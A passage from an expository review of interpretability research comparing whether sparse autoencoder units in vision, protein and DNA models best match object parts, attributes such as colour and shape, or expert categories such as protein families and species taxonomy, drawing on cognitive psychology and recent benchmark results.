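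Irving Biederman's theory of recognition by components (1987) also specifies what the pieces are. After cutting at the concavities, the visual system matches each piece to one of a small set of simple volumes called geons, such as bricks, cylinders, cones and curved tubes. Biederman defined them by four properties: whether the cross-section has straight or curved edges, which of three kinds of symmetry it has, whether it stays constant, expands, or expands and then contracts along the axis, and whether the axis is straight or curved. That gives $2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 36$ geons. These properties look the same from most viewpoints. A straight edge, for example, looks straight from almost anywhere. The theory describes an object as a few geons in a certain arrangement. A mug is a cylinder with a curved tube on its side, and a bucket has the same two geons with the tube over the top.

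Biederman supported this with line drawings from which he had deleted some of the contour. People could usually still name the object if the gaps fell where the line could be filled in by continuing it, but not if the gaps removed the concavities. The main objections are these:

- **Viewpoint.** The theory predicts that people should recognise an object about equally well from any angle that shows the same geons. In the 1990s, Michael Tarr and colleagues found that turning even a single geon slowed people down.
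- **Fine distinctions.** A robin and a song thrush have the same geons in the same arrangement. As Murphy notes, Biederman gave colour and texture only a secondary role, and they are what separates these two birds.
- **Irregular things.** Bushes, loaves of bread and crumpled clothes have no obvious division into simple volumes.
- **Photographs.** The theory starts from clean edges, and reliably extracting geons from ordinary photographs has proved very difficult.

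"Part" also means different things in different theories. A mug's handle and a cat's tail are both roughly curved tubes. A unit that fired on both would be a good geon detector, but someone who expected nameable parts would call it mixed.

### Why SAEs break parts up

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have no rule for dividing objects at creases and no list of volumes to look for, often find pieces smaller than any named part. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) describes activation maps with holes in the middle of an object, and neighbouring patches of one region that activate different units.

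They trace some of this to the training objective, which simply adds up the standard SAE loss over the patches. For an image with 256 patches,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{256} \Big( \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z_i \rVert_1 \Big)$$

where $i$ numbers the patches. A sum is the same in any order. So if you computed DINOv2's activations for the robin photograph and then shuffled the 256 patches like tiles, the SAE would activate the same units on each patch and the loss would not change at all. TopK and BatchTopK have no term for adjacency either.

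Suppose four patches in a row cover the robin's breast. One solution has a single unit active at 1 on all four. Another has two units, A and B, that alternate across the patches. The sparsity penalty is $4\lambda$ in both cases, so if B reconstructs its two patches slightly better than the single unit does, the second solution has the lower loss. The patches' activations are far from independent. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of patches picked at random from the same image.

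The shuffling argument shows that the SAE's training loss adds no penalty for fragments, not that an SAE must produce them. DINOv2 has already passed information between patches before the SAE receives them, so all the patches on a robin may contain a common "bird" component that one unit can pick up. A second cause of fragments would remain even with a spatial term. When few units can be active, pieces of a concept may reconstruct the activations better than the whole concept does.

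### Spatial-SAE

Spatial-SAE, the remedy that Mencattini and colleagues propose, gives each patch two codes. The smooth code $s_i$ is for content that continues across neighbouring patches, such as grass or the side of a car. The local code $r_i$ is for things that change from one patch to the next, such as edges and small objects. With $D$ for the dictionary of directions, the objective for one image is

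$$\sum_i \Big( \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert x_i - (s_i + r_i)D \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \lVert s_i \rVert_1 + \lambda_R \lVert r_i \rVert_1 \Big) + \frac{\mu}{2}\Big[ \sum_{i \sim j} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2 + \kappa \sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2 - \sum_{i \sim j} \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert^2 \Big]$$

where $i \sim j$ runs over pairs of neighbouring patches. (The $\kappa$ here is a constant that keeps the local terms from becoming negative, and has nothing to do with curvature.) The first term in the square brackets makes it costly for neighbours to have different smooth codes. In the example of the robin's breast, it adds nothing when one unit covers all four patches. When two units take turns, each adjacent pair differs by 1 on both units, which adds 2 for each of the three pairs, or 6 in total. The last term does the opposite for the local codes and rewards contrast between neighbours.

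The encoder computes the smooth code from only the 12 nearest patches, excluding the patch itself. A second encoder then computes the local code from what remains after the smooth code's reconstruction is subtracted.

Mencattini and colleagues first tested this on synthetic activations built from known directions, so they could check which directions each method recovered. They report that Spatial-SAE had better recovery in an average of 288 of 300 settings (60 generator configurations with five random seeds each) across four activation rules. With TopK and BatchTopK, it did better in every comparison on the recovery measures, and with ReLU it did better in about 86%.

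Most of the 288 wins could have come from information that nobody has about a real model. In these tests, Spatial-SAE received the true smooth and local components separately, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. In another 159 configurations, a version with the two components but no spatial penalty beat the ordinary SAE at least 98% of the time. The penalty also helped, improving F1 in 91% of those configurations at its lowest strength.

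The tests on DINOv2 are fairer, because there the encoder has to work out the split for itself. They used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which annotators labelled every pixel. For each class, the score takes the F1 of the best single unit and divides it by the F1 of a linear classifier trained on the same activations. With about 16 active units per patch, the results were:

| Activation rule | Score, ordinary SAE | Score, Spatial-SAE | Variance reconstructed, ordinary SAE | Variance reconstructed, Spatial-SAE |
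|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9% | 60.3% | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| ReLU | 50.5% | 55.5% | 53.7% | 39.1% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per unit) | 52.1% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 41.4% |

The same settings also raised the scores on a second dataset, COCO-Stuff, by 1.4 to 7.1 points. A language model rated the activation maps without being told which method had produced them, and it rated Spatial-SAE's maps higher for all four rules.

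Spatial-SAE loses a lot of reconstruction accuracy. An ordinary TopK SAE with only eight active units captures 61.1% of the variance, more than Spatial-SAE does with 16. Mencattini and colleagues reply that the loss is mostly in fine spatial detail, "where concepts do not live". That is reasonable for ceilings, grass and swimming pools, which are typical of the classes in ADE20K, but less convincing for parts. A robin's beak might fill a single patch, which would make it fine spatial detail. The local code could represent it, but in the TopK version the local code gets only two of the 16 active units. So these results are good evidence that a spatial term reduces fragmentation, but they don't show that the larger pieces are parts.

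More smoothing isn't always better. In one series of runs, a penalty 100 times stronger than the chosen setting made the codes follow the annotated regions more closely overall, but single units matched classes far less well.

### DisParQ

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, aim at parts directly. Their method also works on a frozen DINOv2 and uses no class labels, part annotations or text, but it replaces the SAE's overlapping units with a division of the picture into regions. It works like this:

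1. DINOv2 processes the image. A small module combines the outputs of its last four layers, and another sharpens the 16-by-16 grid of patches to 32 by 32. Each position $u$ now has a list of numbers $z_u$.
2. The method compares every position with 1,024 learned prototypes, one for each concept. The closer $z_u$ is to prototype $w_n$, the larger that concept's share of the position:

$$A_{n,u} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z_u - w_n \rVert^2)}{\sum_m \exp(-\lVert z_u - w_m \rVert^2)}$$

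3. It averages each concept's share over the whole picture and keeps the 16 concepts with the highest averages.
4. It assigns each position to the closest of those 16. A position on the beak therefore belongs to exactly one concept, and can't count as both beak and bird.
5. For each region, it averages the activations and subtracts the prototype (after scaling both to length one). The difference describes how this particular beak departs from the standard beak. A separate code stores it as 16 symbols, each with 64 possible values.
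6. A small transformer receives only the map of concepts and the appearance codes, and has to predict DINOv2's summary of the whole image. Training rewards it for getting close.

DisParQ adds several training terms that encourage compact and stable regions. One penalises assigning neighbouring positions with similar activations to different concepts. Removing it barely affected classification but roughly halved consistency, which measures whether a concept marks the same part in every image. DisParQ therefore needs an explicit preference for connected regions, as Spatial-SAE does.

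A linear classifier trained on DisParQ's predicted summaries reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2's own summary. So describing an image with at most 16 regions keeps nearly all the information this task requires.

To find out whether the regions are parts, Pardyl and colleagues compared them with PartImageNet, a set of photographs with outlines for 40 kinds of part. DisParQ came first among the methods trained without labels on seven of ten measures. Three of the measures of part quality are especially informative:

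| Measure | TopK SAE | Best other method without labels | DisParQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 68.8% | 82.1% | 81.5% |
| Locality | 20.6% | 30.5% | 36.4% |
| Consistency | 9.8% | 12.4% | 16.3% |

Purity is the share of annotated area that would get the right label if you named each concept after the part it covers most often. Locality is the IoU between a part and whichever concept fits it best in that image. Consistency is also an IoU, but it requires the same concept to fit the part in every image. DisParQ clearly leads the SAE, but its average consistency of 16% is low. The drop from 36% locality to 16% consistency suggests that DisParQ is better at outlining a part in one photograph than at using the same concept for it in the next.

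The retrieval test takes an annotated part in one image, describes it by the concepts inside it, and ranks the parts in all other images by similarity. With DisParQ, the top result was the same kind of part 79.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the best competitor and 58.3% for the best TopK SAE. A ranking that used only the broad type of object would get 43.9%. Over the full ranking, DisParQ's average precision was 30.5%, so many of the matching parts were far down the list. PartImageNet counts a bird's head and a four-legged animal's head as different parts, so the test shows that a concept can carry over from one bird to another. It doesn't show that a concept carries over from birds to dogs, and that kind of transfer is much of the appeal of parts.

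In a user study, 120 people looked at examples of a concept and picked the matching region out of four in a new image. They were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net (an earlier method based on prototypes) and 53% for CFM (a dictionary of concepts tied to language), compared with 25% for guessing. They also rated DisParQ's concepts as the most consistent. The study didn't test an ordinary SAE trained on DINOv2, so it doesn't show how much easier DisParQ's concepts are to read than the units most researchers use.

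Pardyl and colleagues also acknowledge that the method sometimes divides a part too finely or groups things that don't belong together, and that it gives every image 16 concepts, background included, however many parts the image contains. The number of concepts per image strongly affects their level. With four instead of 16, consistency fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, while classification accuracy rose by half a point. With 8,192 prototypes instead of 1,024, purity rose by 4 points and consistency fell to 5.8%, because small fragments are pure but rarely recur. Accuracy stayed between 88.1% and 90.2% in all 20 combinations they tried on PartImageNet. Good classification is therefore almost no evidence that a model's units are at the level of parts.

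The appearance codes complicate the accuracy result further. Specifying one of 1,024 concepts takes 10 bits, but an appearance code has 96. When Pardyl and colleagues removed the appearance codes from a trained model, accuracy on PartImageNet fell by 12.2 points. With a much smaller code, which allowed 64 possible looks for each concept, accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the full version. DINOv2's activations at the beak can already contain information about the rest of the animal, and the appearance code can pass that on. A code attached to the beak might therefore record the species, so these results don't show that the type of beak is enough to identify the bird.

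## The case for attributes

A robin's breast is a part, but it stands out in a photograph because it is red. Colour is an attribute, as are texture, material, size and function. The main argument for matching units to attributes is that a few attributes can describe a very large number of things.

### Twenty units or a hundred

Suppose a set of pictures shows objects in ten colours and ten shapes. A dictionary of attributes needs 20 units, with two active on each object. A dictionary of combinations (red triangle, red square and so on) needs 100 units, with one active on each object. If the objects also come in ten textures, the totals are 30 and 1,000. With $d$ dimensions of $n$ values each, attributes take $nd$ units and combinations take $n^d$.

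Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, compares these schemes in networks of simple on-off neurons, using coloured shapes as the example. Olah argues that the attribute scheme is much better for interpretability because people can understand it one component at a time, however many combinations exist. It also covers new combinations. A blue tomato needs no new unit if there are already units for blue and for tomatoes, whereas an SAE dictionary of combinations has a blue-tomato unit only if its training data contained enough blue tomatoes. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give an example from language in which "inspiring" and "architecture" might both be common enough for an SAE to find, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare.

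However, combined units can do some things that attribute units can't. Suppose a later neuron should fire on black circles and white triangles, but not on black triangles or white circles. The neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total is above a threshold. With attribute units, the totals for the two wanted objects add up to the weights for black, circle, white and triangle. The totals for the two unwanted objects add up to the same number, so the wanted totals can't both be above the threshold while the unwanted totals are both below it. With a unit for each combination, the neuron can simply give high weights to the two wanted combinations and low weights to the others.

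Combined units can also take up less room in the model. Only one is active per object, so their directions can overlap without much confusion. Olah gives the example of a code that represents 16 coloured shapes with four neurons. Attributes occur together, so overlap between their directions causes more confusion. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), if a single linear map has to read back every combination of active features, the width required grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. So a shorter list of units doesn't necessarily let a model store information in less space.

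The count also depends on attributes being visible. Colour and texture are visible, but real size often isn't. A nearby mouse can fill more patches than a distant elephant, so a unit for real size would need information about distance or about what the object is. Function is even harder to detect. A unit that fires on everything people sit on might only be detecting flat horizontal surfaces at knee height.

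### Feature composition

Even if attributes are the better description, training an SAE may not produce them. The sparsity penalty rewards merging attributes that occur together into one unit, as with the red-bird-breast unit described earlier. Researchers call this feature composition. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six units, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination.

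By the same arithmetic as for the red-bird-breast unit, a red triangle incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$ with two attribute units and about $1.41\lambda$ with one combined unit. What the SAE can do about this depends on its width:

- With 20 units for ten colours and ten shapes, attributes reconstruct all 100 objects perfectly. Twenty combined units would match only 20 of them.
- With 100 units, combinations also reconstruct everything perfectly, and at a lower penalty.
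- In between, the SAE can keep the 20 attributes and spend its spare units on combinations. A unit for a combination that makes up a share $p$ of the data lowers the average penalty by about $0.59\lambda p$, so the most common combinations are worth the most.

In the third case, a unit for red tomatoes would be worth having long before one for blue tomatoes. The general red unit might then not activate on red tomatoes, which would lower its recall for the annotation "red".

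SAEs don't always combine features into one unit. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a toy dataset with four independent features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. The SAE recovered them perfectly, with one unit per feature. But with those probabilities, about 96% of inputs contain at most one feature, so a combined unit would rarely be useful. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives "red triangle" as the expected result when colour and shape often occur together. In photographs they always do, since every visible object has a colour, a shape and a texture, so attributes are close to the worst case for an SAE.

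To look for composition in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 units. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from a dictionary of only 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four at a time. It split the unit for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a unit's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

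This is good evidence that many units in wide dictionaries are combinations, but weaker evidence that their components are attributes. One component, "famous people", is a category, and the meta-SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which leaves much of each unit unexplained.

Researchers have tried to discourage composition during training. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalises units that are easy to decompose. On GPT-2 models, units trained with the penalty fired together less often, even after correcting for how often each one fired, and scored better on automated interpretability tests. Joint training without the penalty made no systematic difference. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges units in a tree, where a child can fire only when its parent does, and reports results on composition that match or beat earlier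 SAEs. A tree is awkward for attributes, though, because each child has only one parent, so a red-triangle unit could go under red or triangle but not both.

### Colour and shape in human vision

People seem to separate colour from shape more readily than a wide SAE does. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that the visual system registers properties such as colour and orientation separately, and across the whole scene at once. In their theory, people then work out which colour goes with which shape by attending to one location after another.

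In their first experiment, six people searched cards showing 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. The background letters were brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition the target was a green T, which has the colour of the Xs and the shape of the Ts. In the other it was any blue letter or any S. Each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the search for a green T, but only 3.1 milliseconds to the search for a blue letter or an S. By the fitted lines, finding the target among 30 letters took about 1.26 seconds for the green T and 0.54 seconds for the other targets. When the target was the only letter on the card, people found the green T just as fast as the others, so the delay came from having several objects whose colours and shapes could be mixed up.

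Treisman and Gelade also tested whether practice would give people a "green T" detector. Two participants did 1,664 trials of the green-T search. They became faster at first, but their search times still rose steadily with the number of letters. An SAE with spare units could easily learn a unit for green Ts after that much exposure.

Later experiments showed the displays for only a fraction of a second. In the last of these, people who placed the target far from its true position still identified it 75% of the time if a single colour or shape defined it. If a combination of the two defined it, they identified it 45% of the time, about what guessing would give. People can evidently know that something is red without knowing where it is.

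Researchers later found that people can search for some combinations of attributes quickly, and Treisman conceded in 1988 that the theory was too simple. But the experiments still support treating colour and shape as separate units in a description meant to match human perception. They don't justify treating every attribute this way. Treisman and Gelade said that nobody can tell in advance which properties are elementary, and that each has to pass the tests.

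### Separable and integral dimensions

The psychologist Wendell Garner had already devised a test for whether people can attend to one property of an object while ignoring another. People sort pictures as fast as they can by one dimension, say shape, while a second dimension, say colour, either stays fixed, varies in step with the first or varies independently of it. If the second dimension doesn't affect their speed, the two are separable, and hue and shape are a standard example. If people sort faster when the dimensions vary together and slower when they vary independently, they can't ignore the second dimension. Such dimensions are integral, and hue and brightness are a standard example.

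So "red" and "triangle" make natural units, but splitting colour further into hue, saturation and brightness doesn't match how people see it. Jones and Goldstone (2013), in *The Structure of Integral Dimensions*, quote Garner's view that integral dimensions are "not really perceived as dimensions at all". Units for regions of colour space, such as pink or navy, would be easier to recognise, even though each is a combination of hue, saturation and brightness. By the economy argument, these units should be split too, but that would be a mistake if the aim is to match human concepts.

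People can learn to separate integral dimensions to some extent. A 2001 experiment used 16 stimuli, such as colours arranged in a circle by brightness and saturation. Participants learned to sort them into two groups on either side of a line through the circle, and then the line turned by 45 or 90 degrees. They did better after the 90-degree turn, which suggests they had learned both the dimension they were sorting by and the one at right angles to it. But the second dimension was also uncorrelated with the first, which could have explained the result instead. Jones and Goldstone built on this design by arranging their stimuli in an ellipse to separate the two explanations, and the results of three experiments supported the right-angle explanation.

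*Processing Integral Dimensions* defends the older view that people process these dimensions as wholes and only occasionally analyse them. The two positions are compatible if analysis takes training or effort. So a unit that tracks only saturation could be coherent, yet someone looking through its top images might not see what the images have in common.

### Dimensions behind similarity judgements

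The best evidence on photographs of real objects, rather than letters or colour patches, comes from THINGS, a collection of images covering 1,854 everyday object categories. Martin Hebart and colleagues (2020) collected odd-one-out judgements on these images. In this task, the third image affects which property matters. For example, a tomato might go with a fire engine if the third image shows a snowman, and with a cucumber if it shows a bicycle.

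Hebart and colleagues then looked for a small set of dimensions that would explain the choices. Each object has a score of zero or more on every dimension, with most scores close to zero, and two objects count as similar if they score highly on the same dimensions. They found 49 dimensions, which predicted individual choices nearly as well as possible, given how consistent people's judgements were. Some are attributes, such as red, round and metallic, and others are broad categories, such as animals, food and clothing. Many are mixtures, such as one that covers both plants and the colour green, so the two types can't be counted cleanly. Even the categories combine as attributes do, since a toy dog can score as both a toy and an animal.

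In 2025, some of the same researchers derived similar dimensions for a small set of neural networks and found mostly visual properties, where people's were more about meaning. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extended the comparison to 162 models:

1. They passed 12 images from each THINGS category, 22,248 in all, through each model and recorded the activations in the second-to-last layer.
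2. They computed how similar every pair of images was to the model.
3. They approximated these similarities with 50 dimensions. If $w_{ik}$ is image $i$'s score on dimension $k$, the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is roughly

$$S_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{50} w_{ik}\,w_{jk}, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0$$

4. They matched each model's dimensions one-to-one with every other model's, and called a dimension universal to the extent that close matches kept turning up.
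5. For 1,059 representative dimensions, people looked at the 64 highest-scoring images and judged whether these shared an object or concept ("semantic"), an appearance ("visual"), both or neither.

The raters found 78% of the least universal dimensions meaningless, compared with only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% were semantic or both semantic and visual, and about 16% were purely visual. Differences between object categories accounted for about 78% of the variation in scores for the most universal tenth of all dimensions and about 29% for the least universal tenth.

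This is weaker evidence against attributes than it seems. What models have in common looks more like categories, but the setup favours that result. Every THINGS image centres on one object, and the analysis used the second-to-last layer, where a classifier's categories should be clearest. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, they found less semantic content. A semantic dimension can also be an attribute. For example, a dimension for things to sit on is about function, and raters would presumably call it semantic.

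The universal dimensions don't account for the whole model either. Removing one damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a model-specific one. They also predict human choices only modestly well. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted which of three items people would pick as the odd one out 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

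### Red breast or red background

The main objection to attribute units is that a list of active attributes doesn't show which object each one belongs to. Units for red, green and bird would all be active for a robin on a lawn, and also for a green parrot on a red blanket. Olah gives the example of a picture with a red circle and a blue square, which activates the same four attribute units as a picture with a blue circle and a red square. Units for combinations, such as red circle, would differ between the two pictures. People have a similar problem when they can't attend to each object. They sometimes report the colour of one with the shape of another, which Treisman and Gelade call an illusory conjunction.

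One reply is that location can link a colour to a part. In a patch-level SAE, one can check whether the red unit is active at the same patches as the breast unit. DisParQ similarly ties each appearance code to one region. This works well for large, well-separated areas, but it is less reliable at edges, where one patch may contain both breast and grass, and it doesn't help with units for the whole image. Also, because patches exchange information, a red unit that is active at one patch may reflect the colour of another.

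A model could also record the link in the activation itself. Wattenberg and Viégas describe several ways to do so, and the simplest uses "slots". Let $x$ be the sum of the feature directions for the object, $y$ the same for the background, and $A$ a fixed matrix that turns directions to point elsewhere. The model stores

$$r = x + Ay$$

A red object contributes the direction $v_{\text{red}}$ and a red background contributes $A v_{\text{red}}$. If $A$ is random, the two directions will be nearly at right angles, and an SAE will probably learn a unit for each. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. If every part had its own slot, the SAE would have separate units for a red breast, a red head and a red wing. These units would suit CUB, a dataset of bird photographs whose labels give colours part by part.

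But ten colours in ten slots make 100 units, the same number as before. The description gets shorter only if someone can work out the matrices, because ten colours and ten matrices then describe all 100 units. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single transformation that pairs up many apparently redundant units, because finding one would be strong evidence that a model works this way.

Wattenberg and Viégas also consider models that multiply features instead of adding them, so that $m$ features could produce $m^2$ units, many for combinations too rare to find. They report that a study of CLIP found little sign of such products. A third possibility is that the model gives related tokens a matching tag. Because the tag would be arbitrary, an SAE might find no unit for it. The two researchers present all of this as conjecture about idealised networks.

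A "red breast" unit could therefore exist for two reasons. The SAE might have combined *red* and *breast* because this lowers the sparsity penalty, or the unit might reflect how the model itself ties a colour to a part. In the idealised setting, a meta-SAE could distinguish these cases. It could split the composed unit into *red* and *breast*, because that unit's direction is their sum, but it wouldn't split the slot unit that way, because the slot unit's direction is nearly at right angles to *red*. A training penalty on decomposable units would likewise discourage composed units but not slot units.

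## The case for expert categories

Anyone can name a unit for red, but most of what a protein model represents has no everyday name. A Nudix box, for example, is a short stretch of protein that biochemists recognise but few other people know. In such fields, the obvious labels for units are the terms specialists already use. A unit for robins would likewise be labelled *Turdus migratorius* instead of "bird".

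Expert categories are also explicit. A species has a published description and usually a preserved specimen that fixes what the name refers to, so two people who disagree about a photograph have a way to settle it. Specialists test and revise their categories, as taxonomists do when DNA contradicts an accepted grouping. People also base decisions on these categories. Conservation laws protect particular species, and a radiologist's grade for an arthritic knee can affect whether the patient has surgery. Someone who finds that a unit matches an expert category can draw on what specialists already know about it.

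However, choosing expert vocabulary doesn't settle which level to match. Biological taxonomy has seven main ranks from kingdom to species, and protein databases label single amino acids, short motifs, long domains and entire families.

A curated list of categories also lets researchers test a label against near misses. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested labels without such a list. They trained SAEs on representations of about 425,000 paper abstracts in astronomy and computer science, and had a language model write a label for each unit. A second model then used the label to predict whether the unit would fire on six abstracts, three that activated it and three that didn't. In astronomy, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was between 0.85 and 0.98. But the abstracts were a random sample, so the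 label "galaxies" might score nearly as well as "dwarf galaxies" for a unit that fires only on dwarf galaxies. With a hierarchy of defined categories, researchers could make the test harder by including papers about other kinds of galaxies.

### Protein units and Swiss-Prot

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn from millions of these strings, usually by predicting hidden letters. Meta's ESM-2 models produce a list of numbers for each amino acid, much as a vision transformer does for each image patch.

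Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 320 neurons per layer. Each SAE had 10,240 units. They compared these with Swiss-Prot, a protein database that curators review by hand, using 50,000 proteins and the 433 annotations that had enough examples. A unit matched an annotation if its F1 was above 0.5 on one half of the proteins and again on the other half. These are the results for the best layers:

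| | Units per layer | Units with a match | Annotations matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 320 | 46 (14%) | 15 (3%) |
| SAE | 10,240 | 2,548 (25%) | 143 (33%) |

Comparing 2,548 units with 46 neurons makes the SAE look better than it is, because the SAE has 32 times as many units. The number of distinct annotations matched is more informative, and it was almost ten times as high with the SAE. Chance matches don't explain the difference, because SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights matched only individual types of amino acid and no biological annotations. The comparison still favors the SAE in one way, because Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept the one that matched annotations best, while the neurons weren't selected this way.

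The expert vocabulary clearly describes something in the model, but two thirds of the annotations had no matching unit even in the best layer, and more than 80% of the units across layers had no matching annotation.

### What counts as a match

Simon and Zou had to change the matching rule to get these numbers. One of their units fires on two positions in a tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. The unit never fires anywhere else, so its precision is 1, but its ordinary recall is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. They therefore measured precision by amino acid and recall by domain:

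$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains in which the unit fires at least once}}{\text{all domains with the annotation}}$$

Under this rule, the unit's recall and F1 are both 1. The rule makes sense for detecting recombinases, but it removes the penalty for being at the wrong level. A unit that fired only on one patch of every bird's breast would count as a perfect match for "bird". A high score therefore shows that a unit fires in every example of a category and nowhere else, but the unit may still represent only a part of each example.

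The threshold of 0.5 also allows the opposite mistake, giving a unit a name that is too specific. Three units matched the annotation for the barrel-shaped region of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of proteins in bacterial outer membranes. One had an F1 of 0.998 and was specific to these receptors. The other two, at 0.793 and 0.611, also fired on similar barrels in other proteins, so the more general name "beta barrel" would suit them better.

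### Units for protein families

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, studied a much larger, 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model. Their main comparisons between layers used TopK SAEs with 4,096 units, 64 of them active at each amino acid. They tested whether a unit's activation could predict that a protein belongs to a particular family in InterPro, a database that classifies proteins by family and domain. They called a unit family-specific if its F1 was above 0.7.

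Many units passed, most of them in early-to-middle layers. SAEs had more family-specific units when their dictionaries were wider or when fewer units were active per amino acid, so agreement with the biologists' classification depends partly on the SAE's settings.

Some of these units respond to one part of one kind of protein, much as a unit might respond only to robins' beaks. One fires strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, the enzymes that make bacteria resistant to penicillin, and only weakly on similar helices in other proteins. Adams and colleagues also found several units for particular sorts of helix, such as buried ones, or for only the start of a helix, where they might have expected a single unit for all helices. Biologists could describe all of these, but a database that labels only "helix" would miss the distinctions.

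The study didn't count matches for single neurons, but it compared linear classifiers trained on the SAE's units with classifiers trained on ESM-2's original activations. The two did about equally well across four prediction tasks, though the SAE's units did better at predicting helices and strands. In the classifier that predicted whether a protein goes to the cell nucleus, the units with the largest weights often fired on nuclear localisation signals, the short sequences that cells use to route proteins there. This is good evidence for expert categories, because neither the SAE nor ESM-2 was trained with labels for these signals.

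### A prophage unit in Evo 2

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the internal representations of Evo 2, a language model of DNA, correspond to several things biologists annotate, including the boundaries of coding regions and sites where proteins bind to DNA. The Evo 2 team used an SAE with 32,768 units. They mostly started with an annotation, compared DNA with and without it, and looked for the unit whose activation differed most. This search can find good matches, but it doesn't show what share of the units match any annotation.

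*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more systematic comparison. In 55 tests using human genome annotations, Evo 2's SAE units did better than its raw activations in 42 and had an F1 above 0.7 in 26.

The best-known unit in Evo 2 fires on prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. Researchers chose it using regions that an existing program, geNomad, had marked as viral. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the unit on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing, was 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad scored about 0.79. The unit's score is impressive given that nobody trained it to find prophages. In some genomes it fired cleanly on the prophages, but in others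 it was noisy or fired elsewhere.

"Prophage" may also be the wrong description. Bacteria keep short fragments of viral DNA from past infections between repeated sequences in their own genomes, and the unit fires on these fragments too. It still fired when the Evo 2 team replaced the fragments with scrambled DNA, which no virologist would call a prophage. The unit seems to respond partly to the surroundings in which viral DNA usually appears. This cue is useful to the model, but it doesn't match the experts' category.

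### Nested units and the tree of life

The species taxonomy is the obvious expert vocabulary for vision models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) compared it with an SAE whose units come in nested groups. Training encourages these groups to run from general to specific. They trained the SAE on CLIP's representations of images from iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs with species labels. They did not use the labels in training, but they set the group sizes to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection's taxonomy.

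To place a unit in the taxonomy, Pach and colleagues took the 16 images that activated it most and found the lowest category shared by each pair. A shared kingdom counts as depth 1, a phylum as 2, a class as 3, an order as 4 and a family as 5. For example, a robin and a gull are both birds but belong to different orders, so their depth is 3. The unit's depth is the average over the pairs. The researchers also scored how similar the images that activate a unit are, with a maximum score of 1.

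| Group size taken from | Average depth | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kingdoms | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 16 phyla | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 69 classes | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 359 orders | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 1,536 families | 4.06 | 0.24 |

They conclude that the SAE's hierarchy can line up with the human one. The later groups are more specific, but the agreement is loose. If each unit in the last group stood for a family, their depth would be at least 5. All five averages fall within about one rank of each other. The first group is deeper than the second, though it has only three units, so its average could easily be due to chance. The measure may also make broad units look narrow, since a unit that fires on all animals might fire most strongly on 16 similar ones.

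It might be unrealistic to expect a closer match, because taxonomists classify by ancestry, while CLIP learned from pictures and captions. A unit for streamlined swimmers would fire on both dolphins and tuna, which share only a phylum. Anyone could see what its images had in common, but it would have a low depth even if it were perfectly coherent.

### Concept bottleneck models

An SAE might or might not produce the units that experts want. A concept bottleneck model has them by design. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2020, split a model into two stages:

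1. The first stage, $g$, takes an image $x$ and predicts a score for each concept on a list that people chose in advance.
2. The second stage, $f$, sees only those scores and predicts the answer.

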